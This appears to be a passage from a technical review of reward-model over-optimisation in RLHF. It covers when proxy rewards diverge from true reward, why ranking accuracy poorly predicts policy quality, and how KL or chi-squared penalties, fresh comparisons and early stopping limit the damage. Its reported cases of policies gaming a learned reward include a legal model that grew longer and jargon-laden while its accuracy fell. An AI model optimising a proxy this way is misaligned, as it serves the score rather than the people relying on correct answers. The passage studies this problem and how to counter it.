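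But not every flawed reward produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to the true reward makes it numerically wrong without affecting best-of-$N$. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward error.

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often the drop occurs in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds. They varied the environment, the true reward and the proxy, and found a drop in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. They explain the drop by treating the possible policies as a polytope, a many-sided solid, in which each reward is a direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the first steps towards higher proxy reward also raise the true reward. When the path reaches a face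 of the polytope, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers sampled rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often the drop occurs in language models.

### Does reward-model accuracy predict policy quality?

Benchmarks usually rate reward models by ranking accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this omits how far apart the scores are. If a policy gives two responses equal probability, the gradient on their log-odds is a quarter of the reward gap. A gap of 0.01 orders the pair as well as a gap of 1 does, but the gradient is 100 times smaller. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses, so training can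 be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own outputs and comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, and also built a compressed version of the true reward with the same order but smaller gaps:

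| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, only the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, only UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, one learned reward improved the policy faster than the true reward did, though learned rewards levelled off sooner. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly an effect of the design, because the compressed reward combines perfect accuracy with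 deliberately low variance. High variance does not make up for low accuracy, however. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the true reward.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 113 reward models. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each reward model chose from 16 responses to maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following tasks. Choosing from 16 samples stays close to the reference distribution, where, in theory, accuracy should matter most.

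The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies near the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to much worse policies because they came from a different line of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline and may explain part of the levelling-off.

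Other findings vary with the comparisons used to measure accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained with them. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites research in which accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor among several measures. Accuracy is informative when the test pairs resemble the policy's outputs, and a fixed benchmark cannot ensure that for every policy.

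### Regularisation, fresh comparisons and early stopping

Developers limit optimisation against a learned reward by penalising the policy's distance from the reference model, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, and stopping training early. These measures reduce the damage from over-optimisation, but each has a weakness.

If a KL penalty keeps a policy within $K$ nats of the reference, no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$. This limits the change to about 0.07 at 0.01 nats, but at 2 nats the limit is 1, which gives no protection. Increasing a response's share of outputs from 1 in 10,000 to one half requires only 3.9 nats, and it raises the coverage coefficient from 1 to 2,500.

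Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the coverage coefficient, which is equivalent to a chi-squared penalty. A response's probability then rises only linearly with its learned reward, whereas it rises exponentially under a KL penalty. They prove that their method achieves the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and that this guarantee still holds as more samples are drawn. With 8,192 samples per question and a weak reward model, best-of-$N$ lowered a small model's accuracy on grade-school maths by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest of four reward models, best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%, so the penalty brought no benefit. The researchers tuned the penalty but fixed the number of samples, which favours their method.

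Logged KL values can also mislead. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model and reported three early checkpoints. Between the first and third, the proxy reward rose but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, even though the KL divergence at the third was only 0.0073. If that were the divergence in nats for whole responses to these questions, accuracy could have moved only about 6 points from the reference model's. The sample is small, but the logged figure is more likely a per-token average, which would give a 300-token answer a divergence of about 2 nats. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

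**Fresh comparisons.** In the earlier example, 63% of outputs are bad after best-of-10,000 sampling, so nearly half of new pairs contain exactly one bad response. Retraining on these pairs would quickly correct the reward model's error. Razin and colleagues' results also favour fresh data. Reward models trained on the policy's own outputs were more accurate on those outputs and had higher variance, while those with high accuracy only on UltraFeedback tended to cause overoptimisation. But a new reward model can have new rare errors, and optimisation will push the policy towards those as well. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which overoptimisation persisted when developers repeated the whole cycle. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists further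 ways to improve the learned reward, including combining several reward models. Combining them reduces the influence of errors that only one model has, but not of errors they share.

**Early stopping.** Stopping at step 240 would have kept the medical model of *Rubric Dropout* at its best, and stopping at step 2,000 would have avoided the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues observed. In both cases the training objective was still improving, so the developer would have needed a separate measure of quality to know when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids a drop in the true reward. Instead of such a measure, it uses an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that angle is at most 30°, no step within 60° of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. The rule may stop too soon when the proxy is better than assumed, and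 nobody knows the angle for a language model. The right moment to stop can also come very early, since the legal model's accuracy was already falling between steps 15 and 30 of 476.

### Annotators' choices and the developer's aim

The regret bounds hold for any choice of true reward. Huang and colleagues, for instance, allow it to be agreement with human preferences or the output of a proof checker. But a reward model fitted to comparisons can only estimate the reward behind the annotators' choices. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Razin and colleagues, another reward model labelled the comparisons instead of human annotators. Such experiments measure how well a policy scores under the model that supplied the labels, but cannot show whether that model rewards the wrong thing.

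Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. The Bradley–Terry reward then favours the wrong answer by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the reference model produces both equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the best KL-regularised policy gives the wrong answer with odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The policy is wrong 98% of the time even though the surrogate is consistent, the reward model matches the annotators' preferences exactly and coverage is excellent. More comparisons from the same annotators would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. Detecting the problem requires evidence from outside the preference data, such as checking whether the answers are correct.
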